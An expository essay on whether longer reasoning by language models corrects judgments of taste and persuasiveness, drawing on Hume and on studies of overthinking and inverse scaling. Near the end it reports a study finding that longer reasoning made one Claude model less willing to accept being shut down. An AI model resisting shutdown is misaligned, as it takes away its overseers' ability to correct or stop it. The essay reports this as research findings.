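# Does longer reasoning correct judgments of quality, taste and persuasiveness?

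## Factual errors, evaluative errors and what counts as fixing one

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, and since 2024 their developers have trained them to do so at length. Longer reasoning of this kind, usually called test-time reasoning, raises accuracy in mathematics and other subjects where someone can check the answer. People also ask these models for judgments that no calculation can settle, such as which of two stories is better, which argument will persuade or which research idea deserves funding. It is much less clear whether longer reasoning corrects mistakes in these judgments or only supplies reasons for them. Psychologists were asking the same question about people long before these models existed.

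A model might add 47, 38 and 26 and get 101 because it carried one ten instead of two. It can check the answer by adding the numbers in another order, or by subtracting 26 and 38 from 101, which leaves 37 instead of 47. The mismatch proves that there is a mistake. Every step of the correction follows a rule, and the search ends when the model reaches 111.

Now suppose the same model reads two short stories and picks the one with the more polished sentences, while most of a panel of readers picks the other. If the model rereads both stories, it may notice that it confused two characters, which is a mistake much like the lost ten. But if it read everything correctly and gives polish more weight than the readers do, it will find no contradiction on the second reading. The same preference will lead it to the same verdict, perhaps with a paragraph of praise for the story it chose.

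*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, two models from the same company, one trained to reason and one not, wrote to the same premise. Seven students of English and psychology chose between the stories without knowing which model had written which, and gave the reasoning model 55.2% of their votes. A set of AI judges, which the researchers had tuned to match human ratings of earlier stories, chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of the pairs. Because the seven students barely agreed with one another, it is hard to say what would make the AI judges' choices wrong.

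### Reasoning models, AI judges and reward models

The reasoning budget, or effort, is the permitted length of test-time reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt way for experimenters to force the length as well. They insert the marker that normally ends the thinking to cut it short, or suppress that marker and add the word "Wait" to make the model continue. One long chain like this is sequential reasoning. The alternative is to run the model several times separately and take the majority answer. The two methods behave quite differently when the error is one of taste.

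Longer reasoning does not always improve answers, even in mathematics. Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps, which includes abandoning a correct answer. When performance falls steadily as reasoning gets longer, researchers call this inverse scaling.

An AI judge is a language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. A reward model has a narrower job: its developers train it on records of human preferences, and it returns a score. Both save the cost of human readers, and both are used to train other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge decides which of two responses is preferable and that decision becomes a training signal. Some of this training is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of one task. A judge that overrates polished writing can therefore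 pass that bias on to the models trained on its decisions.

### Can a matter of taste contain an error?

A factual error is a wrong answer to a question that calculation, observation or a record can settle. An evaluative error is a verdict on how good, tasteful, right or persuasive something is that departs from the stated reference standard it is scored against. The standard needs to be stated because the same verdict can be an error when scored against expert critics' judgments but correct when scored against what most readers enjoy.

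A subjectivist will object that the definition assumes an error where none exists. The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out this objection in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before answering it. Opinions about matters of fact refer to something outside themselves, so of a thousand different opinions on one question, only one is true. But "All sentiment is right; because sentiment has a reference to nothing beyond itself", so a thousand people may feel different things about one poem without any of them being mistaken. On this view, an AI judge's preference for polish is a taste rather than an error, so there is nothing for longer reasoning to correct.

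Hume begins his answer with cases in which nobody believes that all tastes are equal. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, he says, is like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. The view seems plausible only when the works are nearly equal. He then explains how one taste can be better than another even though beauty is a feeling. Objects have qualities that tend to produce certain feelings, and some people detect those qualities better than others. In a story he borrows from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When they empty the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, which explains both flavors.

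For Hume, the best critics combine good sense, delicacy, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and the standard of taste is the verdict on which such critics converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes this position as a subjectivism that does not lead to relativism. It also quotes an earlier remark of Hume's that "a false relish may frequently be corrected by argument and reflection". In his essay on taste, Hume says that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of any piece and hides how its parts fit together, so a critic should read it more than once. This supports thinking longer, but only to a limited extent, because practice and comparison come from years spent with other works rather than another hour with the same poem.

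Hume called the question of who these critics are embarrassing, but replied that whether a given person has good sense and an unprejudiced mind is at least a question of fact. Most disputes about stories, however, can't be settled by a discovery like the key at the bottom of the cask, so it is tempting to identify good critics by whether their verdicts seem right. Hume also conceded that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard ranks those preferences.

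The reply works reasonably well for experiments, because agreement can be measured. A departure from the verdict of qualified people is an error in a useful sense only when those people agree. The research on stories offers examples of both agreement and disagreement. In an earlier collection of 97 stories that differed widely in quality, average ratings were moderately reliable, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the 60 newer pairs, agreement between individual readers was 0.070 on a scale where 0 is chance. The figures are not directly comparable, since the first describes averaged ratings and the second single votes, but they fit the pattern Hume described, in which people roughly agree when comparing Milton with Ogilby and agree very little about two writers of similar merit.

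### Four substitutes for the ideal critic

No experimenter can assemble Hume's critics, so studies use one of four substitutes.

Expert preference is the closest substitute for an answer key. Editors, writing teachers or senior scientists give their verdicts, and the judge scores a point for each match. But someone has to choose the experts, and those who trained in the same places may have adopted the same fashions. Experts are also expensive, so the panels tend to be small.

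Other studies label each item by the majority vote of a panel of ordinary readers. This is cheaper and covers more kinds of reader, but a four-to-three vote produces the same label as a seven-to-none vote. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* one reader favoured the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another 36.7%. When readers differ this much, a judge that disagrees with a four-to-three majority still agrees with three of the seven readers.

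Later outcomes, such as sales, citations or the success of a research project, have the advantage that they aren't decided by anyone's opinion at the time of judging. But luck and publicity also affect outcomes, and work that was never published or funded has no outcome to measure. Hume distrusted early success because "Authority or prejudice may give a temporary vogue to a bad poet", and looked instead to admiration that lasts for centuries, which is longer than experimenters can wait.

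Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinion, showing them an argument and asking again. The size of the shift is a fact, but only about those people on that day, and the same argument may not move another audience. The shift also doesn't measure whether the argument is sound.

For any of the four, the realistic target is the agreement ceiling, which is how often qualified people agree with the standard, rather than a perfect score. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated this ceiling for two collections of human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance. On one collection, the best AI judge scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920, so the judge had room to improve. On the other, the judge scored 0.620 and people scored only 0.562. A judge can exceed the ceiling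 because a single person is a noisy guide to what a group thinks. Once it does, any remaining disagreement is weak evidence that the judge, rather than the standard, is wrong.

### Bias from wrong weights, and noise

A simple model makes it easier to see what more thinking could repair. Suppose a judge compares stories A and B on several features. Let $d_j$ be A's lead over B on feature $j$, negative if B is ahead, and let $w_j$ be the weight the judge gives that feature. The judge's overall score for A against B is

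$$D = \sum_j w_j d_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise, an error that varies from one attempt to the next. The judge picks A if $D$ is above zero. The reference standard has weights of its own, $w_j^*$, so the judge's error is

$$D - D^* = \sum_j (w_j - w_j^*)\,d_j + \varepsilon.$$

The sum on the right is bias, an error that repeats in the same direction.

Suppose story A leads story B by 2 points on polish, and B leads A by 3 on surprise. A judge who weights polish at 0.8 and surprise at 0.2 scores the pair at 1.6 − 0.6 = +1.0 and prefers A. Readers who weight them at 0.3 and 0.7 score it at 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5 and prefer B. The judge's bias is the difference between these scores, 2.5 points. If each of the judge's attempts also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2, a single attempt picks A, the wrong story by the readers' standard, about 69% of the time.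 Averaging $n$ independent attempts makes the judge more consistent but more often wrong, because it divides the variance of the noise by $n$ without changing the bias. The average of 4 attempts picks A about 84% of the time, and the average of 16 about 98%.

Voting works the same way. If each of 11 independent attempts is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

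The vote is right about 75% of the time on an item that the judge gets right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time on an item that the judge gets right 40% of the time. Its effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of items. If 70 items in a hundred are of the 60% kind and 30 are of the 40% kind, the vote raises overall accuracy from 54% to about 60%, and adding more votes can't raise it above 70%. With equal numbers of each, the vote changes many verdicts but overall accuracy stays at 50%.

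Psychologists have used a closely related model, called the lens model, since the 1960s. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled results from 259 tasks in which people predicted an outcome from a set of cues. On average, people's judgments correlated with the outcome at 0.55. A formula that applied each person's own cue weights consistently would have raised that to 0.64. So some of the error came from inconsistency, and removing it would not have corrected the weights themselves. The most effective feedback for learners was information about the task, such as how much each cue really counts.

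Repeated guesses by one person show the same split. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a giant champagne glass at Dutch casinos. When $t$ guesses from the same player were averaged, the squared error followed the curve $a/t + b$, where $a/t$ shrinks as guesses are added and $b$ stays constant. Averaging ten guesses from one player gave a larger error, on average, than averaging one guess each from two players. Repetition can help even less after training. In an experiment on estimating quantities, *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* found that practice cut the squared error of first guesses about fivefold. Averaging a person's own guesses then brought no further gain, although some bias remained. The two parts of the error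 separate this cleanly because the guesses are about facts, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

AI judges look much like the trained guessers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predicted the votes of individual people, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Yang and colleagues tested a small judge on a deliberately tricky set of comparisons, and its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Adding different judges helps more, but less than their number suggests. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges together provide as much evidence as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

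*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether weights are the source of the bias. The researchers asked 21 AI judges to compare some 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges picked opposite winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. The researchers then kept every attribute judgment fixed and refitted only the weights to match reference labels. Agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. The new weights closed about a sixth of the gap to full agreement, which supports the weighting model as a partial explanation. Some of the remaining gap must come from disagreement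 within the labels themselves.

### Where a chain of reasoning differs from a vote

A single chain of reasoning is in one respect weaker than a vote, because its attempts are not independent. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that each new answer in a chain builds on the answers before it, and that models often start repeating themselves. The casino players had a similar problem. Two guesses a player entered at the same moment correlated at more than 0.8, and averaging them cut the squared error by 16 to 18%. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, averaging cut it by about 30%. Forgetting the first answer seems to help, but in a chain of reasoning the earlier conclusions remain available to the model.

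Unlike a vote, a chain of reasoning can add evidence or a check that was missing from the first attempt, so it could reduce bias as well as noise. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) lists the attractions of sequential reasoning as building on past thoughts, trying different approaches and verifying earlier stages. A judge could do this by going back to the text, recalling a comparable work or applying a written criterion it had neglected. But longer reasoning could also increase bias. A judge that uses the extra length on whatever is easiest to put into words may give those features more weight than before.

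Most verdicts depend partly on facts, and these are the clearest things to check. Suppose the judge of the two stories skimmed the twist in B and gave B a lead of 1 on surprise when its true lead was 3. With equal weights of 0.5, the judge scores the pair at +0.5 and picks A. Rereading corrects the lead to 3, which lowers the score to −0.5 and moves the verdict to B, as happened with the readers. The judge with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 corrects the same error by rereading, but its score only falls from +1.4 to +1.0, so it still picks A. Reviewers clear up misreadings of this kind when they discuss a research proposal.

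The checkable parts of the task may account for a fair share of disagreement. When the judges that Cao and colleagues compared picked opposite winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on whose final answer was correct only 66.0% of the time. Both figures are far below the average for all attributes. So when longer reasoning improves a judge's record, it may do so by improving the judge's handling of the checkable parts, without changing the judge's taste.

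### Four tests of correction

Correction, in the strict sense, occurs when further thought changes a verdict and brings it closer to the reference standard. Rationalization is producing reasons for a verdict that those reasons did not cause. The two can look identical from outside, since both end in a confident paragraph. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. With more thought, does agreement with the standard rise? The comparison has to hold the judge and the items fixed and vary only the thinking. A useful control spends the same effort on a majority vote of short attempts. If the long chain beats the vote, it has done something that cancelling noise cannot explain.

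2. Do verdicts become less sensitive to irrelevant changes? The standard example is the order in which the judge sees two texts. One fairly strong judge that Yang and colleagues tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order. This test needs no reference standard, because if one text is better, a judge that picks each in turn must be wrong once. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the written explanation made most judges less consistent, although a few of the strongest held steady on hard comparisons. A consistent judge may of course be consistently mistaken.

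3. Do changes of mind go towards the standard more often than away from it? For two-way choices on the same items, the difference between the two counts equals the change in agreement, but the counts themselves show how much good judgment the thinking destroyed on the way. They also need a baseline. A judge that is right on 70 items in a hundred and reverses 20 verdicts at random will, on average, spoil 14 and repair 6. A judge that starts below 50% passes this test by flipping coins.

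4. Do the stated reasons match what moves the verdict? If a judge credits a story's emotional depth, then editing the depth should change the verdict, and editing something it never mentioned, such as sentence length, should not. The AI judges' preference for the reasoning models' stories did partly track sentence length. A judge can fail here and still have improved on the other three counts, in which case the thinking helped and the explanation is a poor guide to how.

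## When longer reasoning helps and hurts on questions with right answers

These tests are easiest to apply to questions with right answers, because agreement with the standard is just accuracy and anyone can see whether a changed answer fixed a mistake or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Longer reasoning also works best on these questions, so the conditions under which it helps with them suggest what it might do for judgments of taste.

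### Gains in mathematics and logic

Before developers trained models to reason at length, users got a similar effect with instructions such as "think step by step", which make a model write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared this kind of prompt with a request for a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

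The team then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Gains reached 41.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.9 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension barely changed. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's answer.

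Even the 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic may overstate the benefit of chain of thought, because it uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues say that a fair comparison would match the computation, for instance by pooling several direct answers, which is the control that the first test of correction requires. In the few results they collected on evaluation, chain of thought greatly improved the rating of dialogues in one proprietary dataset but did not improve essay scoring.

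Models trained to reason show a similar split at much higher accuracy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with thinking switched on and off. On the 77 questions of an official LSAT, thinking raised GPT-5 from 93.5% to 98.7% and Opus 4 from 90.9% to 98.7%. Thinking never turned a right answer into a wrong one. This result passes the third test, although thinking corrected only ten answers across the two models. On another 1,037 questions, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and Opus 4 gained 2.5. Nearly all of Opus 4's gain came in the logical reasoning sections, where accuracy rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 in reading comprehension.

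Forecasting is closer to evaluation, since a later outcome is one of the substitutes for Hume's ideal critic. *FutureSim* (2026) replayed world events to GPT-5.5 and asked it for predictions at each of its five effort settings. Accuracy improved as effort rose to "high" but did not improve further at the top setting, "xhigh". The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so part of the gain may come from gathering more information rather than thinking longer.

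Extra reasoning stops improving accuracy sooner on easier questions. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models. Their accuracy levelled off at moderate amounts of computation on the easier mathematics sets, but much later on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

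### Why written steps help

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. If it answers at once, it has to fit the whole solution into that computation. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them in later steps, as a person uses scrap paper.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from executing it. In one of the word problems they used, Courtney says that there were 48 people, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning turns this into the equation 1.2*x* = 48, and execution solves it to get 40, which can be checked by multiplying by 1.2. The researchers had models write the plan as a short formal program, then either state the answer immediately, work through the steps in writing, or hand the program to a computer. On many datasets, the plan alone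 did not account for most of the gain. Working through the steps in writing helped considerably more, and running the program on a computer worked better still in most settings.

This is discouraging for judgments of taste, because a judge can plan to weigh how polished each story is against how surprising it is, but has no procedure for turning that plan into a verdict.

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) isolates the benefit of written steps by using rules of logic. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two statements is true, so knowing whether one of them is true doesn't help predict the result. As problems with such rules grew, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3's direct answers quickly fell towards chance or zero, while DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, stayed nearly perfect.

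Written steps help much less when the answer depends on a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking did not reliably improve answers to factual questions, although models could still do better with thinking on than off. In some cases a model was unsure at first but became confident in a wrong answer as it reasoned. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that length does not itself improve answers. Extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and something reliable can evaluate them. In mathematics, substituting an answer back into the problem can provide that check, but judging stories reliably would already require good taste.

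### Abandoning correct answers

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional stretch of reasoning helps or hurts. They ran two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They tested 32 reasoning budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off or extending it with the word "Wait" to fit each budget.

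| Reasoning budget (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1-32B, % correct | s1-32B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

The first 1,500 extra tokens raised R1's accuracy by almost ten points, while the 4,000 tokens after the 8,000 mark raised it by two. The last 4,000 lowered it by 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60, so the evidence for the levelling off is much stronger than the evidence for the decline. GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, gives the decline a little more support. R1's accuracy there peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000.

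Zhou and colleagues also counted changes of answer, as the third test requires. They report that repairs outnumbered losses at low token budgets and that the balance reversed at about 7,000 tokens. That pattern is plausible, but the counts are inconsistent with the accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onwards, the paper lists 79 correct answers lost and 24 mistakes repaired. That would be a net loss of 55 answers on a set of 60 problems, but accuracy over the same range fell by the equivalent of half a problem.

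Some simple arithmetic explains why a reversal of this kind should come sooner on easy problems. Suppose another stretch of reasoning repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is already right, accuracy changes by

$$r(1-p) - sp,$$

which is positive only while $p$ is below $r/(r+s)$. With $r$ at 0.2 and $s$ at 0.03, the threshold is 87%. A model with 30 right answers in a hundred gains about 13 from the extra reasoning, but a model with 90 right loses slightly, because it has few mistakes left to repair. The results on MATH-500, whose problems carry difficulty ratings, fit this account. The best budget there was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

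The researchers read 80 of the cases in which R1 lost a correct answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. On one counting problem, it had reached the correct answer, 220, by 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had suggested that it might have overcounted, and it changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried a second method, often a valid one, and made a mistake carrying it out. In the other ten it fell into repeating itself. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the right answer and then abandon it, on tests with images as well as on purely verbal ones. These errors rarely came from arithmetic. More often the logic drifted or the model reinterpreted the picture, and both kinds of mistake are harder to catch than a wrong sum.

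Some of the link between length and error may come from problem difficulty rather than length itself. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens, and difficulty could account for much of that. Zhou and colleagues found that among responses that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced to, those containing phrases such as "let me reconsider" were 12% less accurate than the rest. Difficulty could also explain some of that gap.

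Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found the opposite association. They drew eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. Responses in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than other responses to the same problem. However, GPT-4o, which labelled the responses for self-correction, could see the right answer, and this may have influenced its labels.

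Nyandwi and colleagues also compared how often small models reached the right answer despite a detectable failure in their reasoning. On MATH-500, models trained to think did so 40.8% of the time and ordinary models 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that depend more on recognising a pattern, the figures were 11.1% for the thinking models and 24.5% for the ordinary ones. The ability to recover from a mistake therefore seems to depend on the kind of task, even among questions with right answers.

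Forcing a model to keep thinking gives better evidence about whether length affects accuracy, because the questions stay the same at every length. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose at first and then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as forced thinking grew from about 1,100 tokens to 15,980. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) didn't force length but compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. Length made little difference on questions that were easy for the model or that it almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of its correct responses and was lower for shorter and longer responses.

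### Tasks on which verbal thinking impairs people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology to predict when reasoning would make models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which people do worse after thinking in words, and tested 2024 models on larger versions of them. They expected reasoning to hurt models too if the harm came from the task or from the limits of language, but not if it came from a limitation that only people have.

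The best known of these effects is verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face in words were worse at recognising it afterwards. People recognise a face largely by how its parts fit together, but they tend to describe it one feature at a time. The effect does not extend to things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement, or to logical problems. It is unclear whether a story is more like a face or a statement in this respect. Experiments on people's tastes in jam and posters are relevant to this question.

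Face recognition was one of the three effects that carried over. In each of 500 problems, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all matched the same verbal description. All six models did worse with chain of thought, although one model's drop was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%.

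The second was learning an artificial grammar. A model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to say how. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, and most of the other models had smaller drops. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly, so it reflects other differences between the two models as well as the effect of reasoning.

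The third involved rules with exceptions. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, three were irrelevant, and each vehicle had a unique colour that identified it. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning pushed the model towards the general rule and away from the answers it had already seen. That rule is a much better explanation than ten facts about colour, but it mislabels two of the ten vehicles.

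The other three effects did not carry over to models in the same way. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Most models were close to chance at this without reasoning, so their accuracy had little room to fall. With reasoning, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored highest on that set without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. On a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning did not significantly change the models' performance, probably because they have no such sense of movement.

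The remaining task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of statements about them. In the original experiment, people chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating, probably because they could not hold all the statements in memory. Models can reread every statement. When the best apartment was clearly better than the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 81% of the time without reasoning and 95% with reasoning. When it was only slightly better, Claude's accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

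Choosing an apartment is the only one of the six tasks that looks like a matter of preference, and reasoning mostly helped. But GPT-4o had scored every statement in advance for its effect on an average tenant, and the correct choice was the apartment with the highest average score. With the weights already set, the choice is close to a long addition, which is the kind of work that written steps improve.

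In the published 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues describe the effects outside the first three tasks as mixed. The psychological approach was still better than chance at finding failures, which were significantly more common and larger among their 50 results than among 378 from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. The explanation for the failures is less certain than the result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to extend the explanation given for artificial grammars to tests of implicit social bias and found important limits to it.

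### Inverse scaling, task by task

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions on which longer reasoning would make models perform worse. They tested three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1). The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the failures are limited to particular kinds of question.

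The researchers varied length in two main ways. In the controlled set-up, they gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt and told it to use all of them. OpenAI's models had only low, medium and high effort settings. In the natural set-up, the researchers specified no budget, drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

They describe five failure modes:

1. Claude models become increasingly distracted by irrelevant information.
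2. OpenAI's models resist distraction but apply memorised solutions to problems that look familiar.
3. Models shift from reasonable assumptions to spurious correlations.
4. All the models have trouble staying focused during complex deductions.
5. Longer reasoning may amplify worrying behaviour, such as expressions of self-preservation.

**Counting with distractors.** In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and you must work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The test has 2,500 questions with numerical distractors like this one and 2,500 with snippets of Python code. Opus 4 scored nearly 100% on the numerical set without reasoning, but between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, and its accuracy on the code set fell to about 80%. o3 stayed accurate on the numerical set.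 On the code set, it started lower but improved with more reasoning effort. In the natural set-up, R1's accuracy on questions with five numerical distractors was 70% for its shortest responses and 30% for its longest.

The written reasoning shows how this happens. Models discussed the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. Gema and colleagues note that the models tried to use everything in the prompt, which is often a good approach.

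A variant presented trivial questions as famous paradoxes. In one, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model is asked how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. In the controlled set-up, o3 did better with more distractors, apparently because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

The grade prediction task used real data on 500 students. The model saw each student's hours of study and sleep, stress level and other habits, and predicted a grade between 0 and 10. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4 gave each feature roughly the right weight. As it reasoned longer, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely.

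In terms of the weighting model, Opus 4 had the right value for every feature, but its weights moved away from the right ones as it reasoned longer. The extra reasoning added no new information about the students. It added text about how sleep and stress might affect a student's work, which is easy to write and sounds sensible. In the controlled set-up, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 all made larger errors with longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B made smaller ones, and the other four models showed no clear trend.

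The researchers then added eight or sixteen worked examples to the prompt, each giving another student's habits and actual grade. All nine models became more accurate, and longer reasoning no longer hurt any of them except o3-mini. The models looked for similar students in the examples and used their grades as a guide. Karelaia and Hogarth similarly found that people learned most from information about how much each cue actually counts.

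**Logic puzzles.** The models solved 200 zebra puzzles, with grids from five by five to eight by eight. In these puzzles they had to use a list of clues about several people to work out, for example, which position the designer occupies. In the controlled set-up, the three Claude models and o3-mini improved with longer reasoning, and the rest showed no clear trend. In the natural set-up, accuracy fell with length for all nine models. In the shortest responses the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried every arrangement and second-guessed deductions they had already made.

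**Questions about survival.** The last task contains 953 questions, such as how the model feels about a plan to unplug it in favour of a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71% or 72% for R1. In its longer responses, Sonnet 4 used more emotional language but often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated. Most of the other 14 safety tasks showed flat or noisy trends.

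Calculation can't settle how Sonnet 4 should feel about being shut down. The researchers judge answers against the one they consider safe, which makes this the only task in the paper that resembles an evaluative judgment. Longer reasoning moved one model away from that standard, moved another slightly towards it and left a third unchanged.

### Does confusion cause both the length and the errors?

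Confusion, rather than length, could explain these results, because a model that gets confused may both write a long response and answer wrongly. The natural set-up doesn't rule this out. Ranking five responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the model may still get confused in one attempt and not in the other four.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the controlled set-up. The model answers every question under every reasoning budget, and the researchers average all the responses at each budget. Confusion should therefore be equally common at every budget unless longer reasoning causes it. Comparing the two set-ups shows which results depend on the weaker, uncontrolled one.

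| Task | Models that got worse, budget requested | Models that got worse, length left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 of 9 (all Claude) | 7 of 9 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 of 9 (all Claude) | 2 of 9 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Confusion is a good explanation for the logic puzzle results, where requested reasoning helped or made no clear difference and only the models' own long responses were worse. It may also explain R1's sharp drop in accuracy on the counting questions, which appeared only in the natural set-up. It does not explain why the Claude models got worse at counting or why grade predictions worsened, because both happened when the prompt set the reasoning budget.

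The controlled prompts told the model to use all its tokens and included words such as "ultrathink", which could suggest that a trivial question was hard. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a milder prompt, telling the model that it didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse at counting with numerical distractors, and Opus 4 still got worse at predicting grades, although by less than before. So the wording probably accounts for only some of the harm.

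The closest thing to a replication is *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages to 11 existing datasets. Accuracy fell as responses grew longer when this material was present, but the relation was mixed without it. The study also ranked responses without controlling their length, so confusion could explain this result too. The models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025.

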